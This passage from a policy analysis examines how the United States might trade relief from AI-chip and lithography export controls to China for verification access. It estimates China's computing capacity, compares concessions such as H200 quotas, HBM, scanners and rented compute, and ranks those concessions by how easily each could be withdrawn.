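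The auditors found 99 checks still open long after BIS should have closed them. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Staff had not closed the other 76 on time, and in 13 cases they had failed to put a buyer with an unsatisfactory result on an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their software could not send reminders. BIS disputed the auditors' wider conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate but accepted their recommendations.

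Such lapses would do much more harm under a bargain. If each quarterly lot of 50,000 H200s could ship only after inspectors had confirmed the previous lot, an overdue visit would delay the shipment, and China could fairly accuse Washington of breaking its side of the deal. The inspections would require far more staff than BIS now has for China.

### The Validated End-User programme

End-use checks mostly follow individual shipments. The Validated End-User (VEU) programme instead gave a trusted company in China standing permission to import listed American goods, so its suppliers did not need a licence for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the programme in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) and adopted it in June 2007.

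Under the proposal, a company would have to show a record of purely civilian work, list each item it wanted to import and explain the item's intended use. It would also have to certify that it would follow the conditions and let US officials visit to check. Exporters would report their shipments to BIS every year, and both exporters and the company would have to keep records for audits. BIS could remove a company that broke the rules.

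SMIC was among the first five companies to receive the status, in October 2007. This is the closest precedent for a Chinese chipmaker accepting American inspections in exchange for tools. But the programme began without a separate agreement with Beijing on the site reviews, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2008 that this limited what BIS could verify. At the time, SMIC was also far behind the leading chipmakers and had fewer secrets that Washington could use against it. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020.

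By 2025 the programme mattered most to foreign-owned fabs: Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC's in Nanjing. Their status under it let them import American tools that the October 2022 controls would otherwise have blocked or delayed. In August 2025 BIS announced that the Samsung and SK Hynix fabs would lose this status on 31 December, and TSMC's fab lost it on the same date. BIS called the programme a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the fabs of breaking its terms.

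Annual licences replaced the standing permission. BIS said it would approve what the fabs needed to keep running but not to expand or upgrade, and it gave all three companies licences for 2026. Annual licences would suit a bargain over verification better than a standing permission, because BIS could add a new condition at each renewal, such as wafer counters in the first year and a check of failed chips in the second.

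The VEU reviews were meant to confirm that a fab was using listed American goods properly, so they would not have provided the information needed for such a bargain. The terms did not require the fab to count its wafers, declare its yield or show visitors any Chinese-made machines. A newer version of the programme, for data centres, is closer to a chip registry. Avellar and Grunewald note that its members must keep logs of their chips and report to BIS twice a year, but BIS does not offer that status to data centres in China.

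### The conditions on H200 sales

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began judging applications case by case. A chip qualifies if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions an exporter must also meet.

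| Condition | What it can verify | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing in an American laboratory | That the chip is the permitted model | Where the chip goes afterwards |
| Shipments to China of no more than half the equivalent US shipments | How many chips exporters have sold legally | Smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of foundry capacity from American customers | Whether American buyers still come first | Anything about the Chinese buyer |
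| Screening of customers | Who the buyer is, and any visible links to the military or blacklisted companies | Hidden owners and later transfers |
| Disclosure of remote users | Who expects to use the chips over the internet | Users who rent through an intermediary |
| No unauthorised resale or remote access | Nothing directly, though it gives BIS grounds for a penalty | Breaches that nobody reports |

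Sending the chips through the American laboratory also lets Washington collect a 25 per cent tariff, which verifies nothing about their use.

BIS can check the first three conditions without anyone entering China. A laboratory in the United States tests the chips, and the exporter's records show how many it sold and to whom. The other conditions depend on facts inside China, which the exporter has to establish mainly from what its customer discloses. Tang and Tran consider this very difficult, because a buyer can move chips after import or act for someone else through a shell company.

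An end-use check could show whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. But if the 180-day limit still applies, an officer would have only until mid-July to request a first visit to a batch delivered in January, although the chips would probably work for years. A buyer could wait for the deadline to pass and then move them to an undeclared data centre.

Stricter conditions might also make the chips less valuable to China. Tang and Tran argue that each new layer of monitoring raises a country's fears of espionage and gives it another reason to use its own hardware. In China, Fudan University's analysis criticised a draft American rule that could have led to US inspections of servers and operating logs in foreign data centres. It called such requirements a direct challenge to the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. The draft, which Washington withdrew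 in March 2026, mainly concerned data centres outside China. Beijing would probably object more strongly to inspections of data centres in China.

### Whether these cases would extend to Chinese tools and fabs

| | End-use checks | VEU programme | H200 licences | Full bargain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who agrees to access | China's commerce ministry, for each visit | The company, when it applies | The buyer, by answering the exporter's questions | China's government, in advance |
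| What is open to checking | Goods in a particular shipment | Listed American goods and records | Sales, buyers and declared users | All advanced AI chips, scanners and fab output |
| Chinese-made chips and tools | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Undeclared sites | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Visits at short notice |
| What China gains | Companies avoid or leave a restrictive list | Imports without individual licences | Chips it could not otherwise buy legally | Chips, parts, servicing or HBM |

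The record suggests that Beijing can arrange a visit within about two months when a named Chinese company stands to lose American supplies and inspectors want to see only American goods. It did so for dozens of organisations in 2022 and 2023. Inspections of H200s in commercial data centres would be a fairly small step from there, if Chinese companies wanted the chips.

The same method would be much weaker at the sites that matter most for counting China's own chip production. Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and SMEE are already on the Entity List, so BIS cannot use the threat of listing to get inspectors in. Washington would have to offer them something, such as spare parts or removal from the list, and it has not tried this since they were listed. Such an offer once worked, as SMIC's VEU status shows, but controls were much looser then and relations were better.

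BIS's legal claim to inspect depends on American goods or technology, so it also has no shipment to verify when a Chinese company builds a scanner from Chinese parts and sells it to a Chinese fab. Access to Chinese-built tools would therefore need a new commitment from Beijing, not just more visits under the existing checks. If a fab uses both imported and Chinese scanners, Washington and its allies could license parts for the imported ones on condition that the fab also put meters on the Chinese ones. No existing licence is known to include such a condition, and a fab that could manage without the parts would have good reason to refuse it.

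Washington could test Beijing's willingness more easily by renegotiating the 2004 understanding, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority recommended. It could ask for more officers, visits within days of a request, and the right to check an H200 for as long as it works. These changes would expose few Chinese secrets, because the chips are American and the visits could be limited to commercial data centres. If Beijing refused them even in return for better chips, it would be very unlikely to accept wafer counters at SMIC.

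## How much computing capability the relief would give China

A quota of H200 chips and a few lithography scanners would both be export-control relief, but they would add different amounts of computing power at different times. The US government would need a common measure before deciding how much verification access to ask for in return. Analysts usually convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many tasks.

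### Estimating the gain from a chip quota

The number of chips delivered overstates what China gains, because some of them replace computing that Chinese companies would have obtained anyway. In H100-equivalents:

net gain = (chips delivered × performance of each) − Chinese chips displaced − smuggled chips replaced − rented computing replaced

Suppose Washington licensed 200,000 H200s a year. The deductions in these three cases are invented.

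| H100-equivalents a year | Little substitution | Some substitution | Heavy substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200s delivered | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chinese chips displaced | 0 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Smuggled chips replaced | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Rented computing replaced | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Net gain | 160,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

H200s are unlikely to displace many Chinese chips while China has a chip shortage. An H200 displaces a Chinese chip only if Huawei or a competitor makes one fewer as a result. If Alibaba bought H200s instead of Huawei's Ascends, another Chinese company would probably buy the Ascends. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

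Smuggling is a larger deduction. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is legitimate, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. But many of the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia were so expensive that they probably contained AI chips.

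Legal H200s would replace only some smuggled chips, since smugglers also offer newer ones. Washington would still benefit, because a licensed H200 could be added to the chip registry on delivery, while a smuggled chip would probably stay hidden.

The deductions also depend on enforcement. If Washington had already stopped smuggling and unlicensed renting, the H200s would not be replacing computing from those sources, and the net gain would approach the full 200,000. Strict enforcement would therefore make each licence more valuable to China and allow Washington to ask for more in return.

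The size of the quota matters more than any of these adjustments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including what Chinese companies rent abroad. A net gain of 160,000 would add about 6 per cent to the central estimate.

Three million H200s would more than double China's computing capability. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire calculated that selling that many in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The existing rules would probably allow somewhat fewer. They limit sales to half the equivalent US volume, which could still permit two million, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

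### What China makes for itself

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing production, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Because most are slower than an H100, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

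Huawei's main shortage is memory. Its 2026 chips fall into four groups according to where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

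About one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. The slower memory in the 950PR keeps production up, but it limits the chip mainly to the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt.

These figures depend more on press reports than they appear to. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but half of that total comes from a Tom's Hardware report of planned 950PR shipments. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

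Earlier estimates disagreed partly because they counted different things. McGuire cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of up to 1.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because memory was short. AI Frontiers cites an estimate of about 800,000 chips from the same firm. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so mistaking dies for chips doubles the count, even before accounting for the memory shortage.

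Epoch AI also now estimates 800,000 for 2025. McGuire had chosen that number as a deliberately aggressive assumption, so Huawei seems to have done much better than he thought likely. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia grew so fast. Even under his aggressive forecast, Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute put Huawei's share lower, at about 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

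Processor dies are easier for China to make than HBM. SemiAnalysis, the source of many reports of the memory shortage, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It expected Ascend chips to need at most 20,000 wafers a month. At 60 chips per wafer and a 40 per cent yield, as in the earlier fab example, that would supply 5.8 million chips a year, almost four times Huawei's current output. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, a faster expansion than SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced lines as a whole.

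Memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

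Better lithography would narrow that difference, but Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced scanners until after 2030, so foreign tools remain essential until then. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in the servicing rules helped its fabs keep restricted tools running.

Huawei plans to get around part of the problem by stacking one processor die on another, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies together. If Huawei can reliably stack large, hot AI chips, scanner relief would be worth less to it in the 2030s.

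### What each concession would add

#### Memory

China would get less computing capability from HBM sold separately than from the same memory inside Nvidia chips. The 200,000 H200s in the quota would contain 1.2 million stacks of HBM. With that many stacks, Huawei could make 300,000 of the smaller version of its 950DT chip, which uses four stacks. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, 240,000 would work. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 120,000 H100s.

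But all of that would be additional Chinese production, made with dies that SMIC could supply. It would also be harder to verify, because Nvidia knows the serial number of every H200 it sells, while the stacks would be built into Chinese chips that inspectors could count only through the registry and the fabs.

#### Scanners

More immersion scanners would let China process more wafers. In the earlier fab example, one scanner made 75,000 exposures a month, enough for 1,500 wafers. If all those wafers carried AI chips, the fab would get 36,000 working chips a month, or 432,000 a year. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, they would add 216,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the entire H200 quota.

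Those chips would also need 1.7 million stacks of HBM. China does not have that much to spare in 2026, so the extra scanner would add little at first. If Washington relaxed HBM controls as well, the fab could use its full output. Washington would need to estimate the combined effect of its concessions, which can be large even when each looks small on its own.

EUV scanners would remove the limit on transistor density. They would add almost nothing in the first year or two, because SMIC would have to install them and develop a new process. The eventual gain could be the largest of any form of relief, since SMIC could then approach the density of TSMC's chips.

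Spare parts and servicing would preserve existing capacity. If missing parts would otherwise stop the scanner in this example for a tenth of the year, repairing it would save the fab about 21,600 H100-equivalents.

#### Rented computing

Chinese developers can rent better chips than they can legally buy. Singer reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. He also reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

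The Tencent chips amount to about 34,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all in one data centre, they would be about 45 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. Licensing that one contract would therefore be a substantial concession, although the access would last only as long as the rental.

| Concession | Shortage it would ease | Illustrative gain in H100-equivalents | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
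| 200,000 H200s | Finished chips | Up to 200,000 | Beijing discourages purchases |
| 1.2 million HBM stacks | Memory | About 120,000 | Packaging failures |
| One immersion scanner | Wafer capacity | Up to 216,000 a year | Too little HBM |
| EUV scanners | Transistor density | Almost none at first, potentially very large later | Years of process development |
| 15,000 rented B200s | Finished chips | About 34,000 during the rental | US licence requirement |

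### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how relief and enforcement would affect the overall American lead. It compared the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. The lead looks smaller by this measure than in comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia, because Chinese companies also use American chips.

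In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American computing but routes their access through large US cloud companies. The American lead peaks in 2027, when the United States has 7 times China's computing capability. By 2030 the lead falls to 5 times if China fails to expand its own chip production, or 3 times if it succeeds.

In the enforcement scenario, Washington and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The US lead doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, then rises to 17 times by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, or falls to 5 times if it grows fast.

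Suppose the US installed base in 2030 is 100 units in every case. Rhodium Group's ratios then imply these Chinese totals:

| | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict enforcement | 6 units (17 times) | 20 units (5 times) |
| Access through US cloud companies | 20 units (5 times) | 33 units (3 times) |

Fast growth in domestic production adds nearly the same amount of computing under either policy, about 14 units under strict enforcement and 13 with cloud access. It changes the ratio much more under strict enforcement because Chinese companies then have little other computing, so their total more than triples, from 6 units to 20. With cloud access, their total rises by only about two-thirds, from 20 units to 33.

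Memory helps explain why the forecasts for domestic production vary so much. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese high-bandwidth memory capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with about one million in 2028. That 2030 output would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

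Rhodium Group's figures also suggest that Washington should separate relief that supplies computing from relief that helps China make it. Licensing cloud access would give China more computing directly (down the table), while supplying HBM or scanners could increase its own production (to the right). If Washington granted both and Chinese production grew rapidly, the American lead would shrink to about 3 times.

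Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely drift between the two scenarios, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. The group considers enforcement against smuggling and unregulated renting necessary under both policies. Washington would therefore have to close both routes before it could control how much computing the relief in a bargain provided.

### What Beijing would pay for

Beijing has shown little interest in the finished chips Washington has offered. Even before the 2025 dispute over the H20, China's state planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules that technically barred the chip from data centres. Rhodium Group thought the rules showed a long-term intention to favour Huawei, even if officials did not enforce them.

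China also resisted the H200. AI Central reports that Chinese customs agents were told to block it soon after Washington cleared it for sale. Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad, while the American licences required the chips to stay in China, so a company could not satisfy both governments. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

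A policy of self-reliance explains Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's chips better than bargaining does. McGuire called the earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also raised this possibility in October 2025, when the better chip under discussion was the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell for China. That explanation was reasonable at the time, but Washington then offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still discouraged purchases. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it has given up a great deal of scarce computing to do so.

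The policy has exceptions. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes reports that officials told AI companies to run their models on Chinese chips but considered allowing H200s for advanced research. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* noted reports that China might relax its restrictions, but H200 deliveries remained highly uncertain, according to the firm's supply-chain checks. TrendForce expected domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

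Chinese companies want H200s more than their government does. AI Frontiers cites reports that they had ordered more than two million, and executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about their limited access to advanced chips. But only the government could grant verification access, so its demand matters more to a bargain.

HBM is the best-documented thing Beijing wants. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted HBM controls relaxed as part of a trade deal. The request fits China's self-reliance policy, because HBM would let Huawei finish more of its own chips. Better scanners and a dependable supply of parts would also support that policy.

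The planned expansion of Chinese data centres would increase that demand. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports a draft plan for a national network, planned for completion by 2028, in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. Chinese factories may not make enough chips in time. Beijing could then buy more foreign chips, delay the network or seek the memory and tools to produce more itself. Its record suggests that it would prefer the memory and tools.

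Beijing probably values HBM most now, while its stockpile of foreign HBM is running out and CXMT is still expanding. By 2028, CXMT could have more than three times as much HBM capacity as in 2026, and Beijing would probably grant less verification access in exchange for imported stacks.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would slow Huawei by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and often makes programs slower. If Nvidia can sell in China, Huawei has fewer users to report faults and less revenue to spend on improvements. Lutnick said the aim of the H20 sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the market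 would be "a disservice to our country", according to Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*.

Software is a real problem for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with Huawei engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also expects CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, to improve as more Chinese companies use it and expose its faults. Nvidia sales that kept those companies on CUDA might delay that improvement.

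H200 sales would do much less to slow Huawei's production. Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, so selling H200s to some of its customers would not create an HBM surplus or leave its production lines idle. Beijing can also require state-backed data centres to buy Chinese chips. Huawei is working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips, which would make it easier for developers to leave Nvidia later.

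Opponents of sales put more weight on the computing itself. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in every other ingredient of AI, including data, researchers, algorithms and electricity. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reached a similar but less sweeping conclusion in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They judged that the G7 countries and their partners dominated semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, while China led in energy and dominated critical raw materials. They also judged the two sides level in AI models.

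Anthropic wants tighter controls to secure an American lead by 2028, and says such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Chips can also affect the competition without being used to train frontier models. Rhodium Group warned that even H20s would help China run AI throughout its economy, especially in manufacturing and logistics.

The dependence argument relies on cloud access slowing Chinese production. In Rhodium Group's later scenarios, relief would not reduce the American lead if cloud access slowed production enough to turn fast growth into slow growth. The lead in 2030 would then be 5 times, the same as under strict enforcement with fast growth. If cloud access did not affect Chinese production, it would reduce the lead from 17 times to 5 with slow growth, or from 5 times to 3 with fast growth. These last two comparisons seem better, because HBM output depends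 mainly on factories that China is building anyway.

Chinese analysts accept part of the opponents' case. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports their view that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing. They also thought Chinese demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. Rhodium Group judged that the October 2022 rules had greatly strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, so the controls are probably speeding up that move too.

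### Pegging exports to Chinese chips

AI Frontiers proposes a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without giving China much better chips. Washington would approve only chips about as powerful as the best ones Chinese companies mass-produce. Prototypes would not count, so China could not raise the limit by building a few exceptional chips. A separate cap on quantity would keep the American advantage in total computing at about 8 or 9 to 1. The proposal puts the current advantage between 9 and 12 to 1.

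Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, favours a stricter version that would allow sales only while the American advantage was at least 10 to 1.

At present, a peg to Huawei's chips would tighten the rules on chip quality. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than the Ascend 910C and twice as much as the 950DT. McGuire expects Huawei to pass the H200 only with the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027. Until then, Washington would offer chips no better than the ones Beijing already wants its companies to buy from Huawei, which would give Beijing little reason to grant verification access.

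Rhodium Group identified another problem with a "sliding scale", its term for relaxing U.S. limits as Chinese chips improve. The policy rewards Beijing for supporting Huawei, because whenever Huawei improves its Ascend chips, Washington must also let Nvidia sell China a better chip. China would get more computing from both companies without becoming more dependent on American chips or goodwill.

The quantity cap is also hard to apply without inspections. Suppose the United States has 28 million H100-equivalents and wants to keep a 9-to-1 advantage, which would allow China 3.1 million. If China has 2.8 million, ChinaTalk's central estimate, Washington could sell it about 310,000 H200s. If China has only 1.8 million, Washington could sell it 1.3 million. If China has 4.8 million, the advantage is already below 6 to 1 and the cap would allow no sales.

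AI Frontiers proposes using intelligence and industry estimates, and choosing a cautious ratio if selling too many chips seems the greater danger. A verified chip registry would reduce the need for that caution. If inspectors could show that China's chip total was near the low end of the estimated range, Washington could safely license far more chips, which would give Beijing a reason to let inspectors count the chips it has.

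## Which concessions could be withdrawn if the deal failed

If an agreement collapsed, an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer the same day. Washington could not recover an H200 chip from a data centre in Shenzhen, and China would go on making new chips with any lithography scanner it had been allowed to buy. Two concessions that give China the same computing power during the deal can therefore leave it with very different amounts afterwards. The table ranks the concessions from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

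| Form of relief | What a cut-off stops | What China keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented computing | All further use | Models it has already trained |
| Tool servicing and spare parts | Repairs, software updates and new parts | Machines that still run, and unused parts |
| HBM | New stacks | Chips that contain it, and any stockpile |
| Finished chips | New deliveries | Several years of use from each chip |
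| Complete tools | New deliveries, and servicing if that ends too | Machines that make more chips |
| Knowledge gained from using tools | Further help from suppliers | All of it |

Even rented computing cannot be fully withdrawn, because the customer keeps any models it has trained. At 40 per cent of top speed, the 34,000 H100-equivalents in Tencent's Japanese contract could perform about 4 × 10^26 training operations in a year. If the contract then ended, Tencent could still run the resulting models on other chips. A customer that rented chips only to run existing models would keep almost nothing, but the data-centre operator would have to distinguish that use from training.

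HBM ranks slightly above finished chips because the same memory adds less computing power in Huawei's chips than in Nvidia's. Cutting off HBM supply would also leave Huawei with processor dies it could not complete. That advantage disappears if China stockpiles HBM, as it did before the December 2024 controls.

### The use left in chips and tools

Suppose Washington allows sales of A chips a year for T years, and each chip lasts L years, with T no greater than L. When sales stop, the oldest chips are T years old, the newest have just arrived and the average age is T/2. The remaining use is

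A × T × (L − T/2) chip-years

where a chip-year is one chip working for one year. If China bought a million chips a year for two years and each lasted five years, it would have bought 10 million chip-years of use. It would have used only 2 million of them by the cut-off, leaving 8 million. If sales continued, the remainder would reach 12.5 million after five years and then stop growing, because old chips would wear out as fast as new ones arrived.

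The calculation is different for a tool because it keeps making chips after the cut-off. If it is making Q chips a year when servicing stops, and its output then declines at a continuous rate d, it will make another Q/d chips. The next table applies this to the immersion scanner in the earlier example, which could add 216,000 H100-equivalents a year if China had enough HBM.

| Time for output to halve | d | H100-equivalents still to come |
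| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 156,000 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 312,000 |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 935,000 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 3.1 million |

Each of those chips would then work for years. If chips last five years, a scanner whose output halved every year would leave China with about 1.6 million H100-equivalent years of use, while a year's quota of 200,000 H200s would leave it with 900,000.

For this reason, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has stricter rules for tools than for chips. Scher and colleagues expect the effects of chip sales to be fairly short-lived because AI chips last only a few years. Every member of the executive council would have to approve sales of tools between treaty members, after the council assessed the risk that the buyer would divert the tools or leave the treaty. Washington and Beijing, the council's first two members, could therefore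 each veto tool sales to the other.

The treaty would also let the council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. Countries could replace old chips and expand modestly, but could not build a stockpile that would help them develop superintelligence soon after withdrawing. A bilateral deal could similarly limit China's chip imports and domestic production together.

### Servicing as leverage

China already has the machines that servicing would keep running. An article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), cites an estimate that Chinese fabs had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion scanners by early 2026, though some may no longer work. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judged in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's older scanners could almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026.

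Fedasiuk and Torres recommend restricting the servicing of those scanners. Under a bargain, Washington and The Hague would instead allow servicing on conditions. For example, they could let ASML service a fab's scanners for three months at a time and renew that permission only if inspectors confirmed that the fab's wafer counters were still working.

Congress may soon change what Washington can offer China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China and restrict servicing. According to 虎嗅网, the bill's definition of servicing includes remote help, calibration, software updates and training as well as repairs. Allied governments would have 150 days to match the American rules before Washington could impose its own on their companies. Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill, with votes likely around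 mid-December.

If the ban on servicing became law, Washington could offer to restore servicing in return for verification access, provided the law let the president waive the ban. Without the ban, the Dutch government would keep most of this leverage, as it still allows ASML to service machines in China (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

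The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the United States was not the boss of Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. He also objected that Washington was asking its allies for tighter controls while selling China very powerful AI chips itself. If the bill passes, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it.

After Washington threatened to act alone, the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing and parts licences expire, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*. But ASML was still servicing SMIC's machines in mid-2025, so the plan evidently did not end servicing. The Dutch government might accept a suspension more readily if it had helped negotiate the agreement and its own inspectors had confirmed the breach.

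### How long scanners would run without support

There appears to be no public measurement of how quickly immersion scanners fail without their maker's support, and forecasts conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced machines might become inoperable the year after a ban. But *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told an event in the United States that the scanners would not necessarily stop and that other companies would immediately take over servicing. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, whose customers' fabs kept running.

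Fouquet has a commercial reason to oppose a ban. ASML earned about €3.3 billion, roughly 28 per cent of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. His examples from other toolmakers are still better evidence than a forecast, but etching or cleaning machines may be easier to maintain than scanners.

Without ASML's servicing, scanners in China would probably decline gradually. A scanner has to position wafers to within nanometres, so small errors reduce yield long before the machine stops. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese fabs can do routine maintenance but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate and repair core modules and to trace complicated faults. Light sources, lenses and wafer stages also have parts that need regular replacement. ASML says on its *Customer Support* page that it meets more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within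 24 hours and stores spares close to customers. Without that supply, a fault that now stops a scanner for a day could stop it for weeks.

AI chips might be the last products to be affected. The scanner in the earlier example could handle 1,500 wafers a month, so 14 like it could handle 20,000 wafers, the most that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei's Ascend chips would need. If nine-tenths of the 343 imported scanners failed, Beijing could assign the remaining 34 to AI chips, provided enough of them were suitable models in good condition. Fabs could also strip failed scanners for parts, which would be easier because about 270 of the 343 are the same model, the NXT:1980i.

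A servicing ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese makers of phones and cars sooner than its AI companies. Beijing would still want to avoid that damage, so Washington might secure verification access by offering to allow servicing, even if withdrawing it would barely reduce China's AI computing at first.

Other suppliers would weaken the leverage further. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner and argued that even one with poor yields would help protect fabs from future Western decisions.

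### What China would learn

Ending servicing might give China knowledge that Washington could not take back. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience in the field, argues that once ASML stopped servicing its machines, Chinese toolmakers would be free to take them apart. They could also collect operating data that the fabs cannot see now and use it to develop their own scanners. He therefore regards the MATCH Act's servicing ban as an irreversible mistake. Chiu concluded nearly the opposite, that American and allied servicing was speeding up the development of Chinese scanners.

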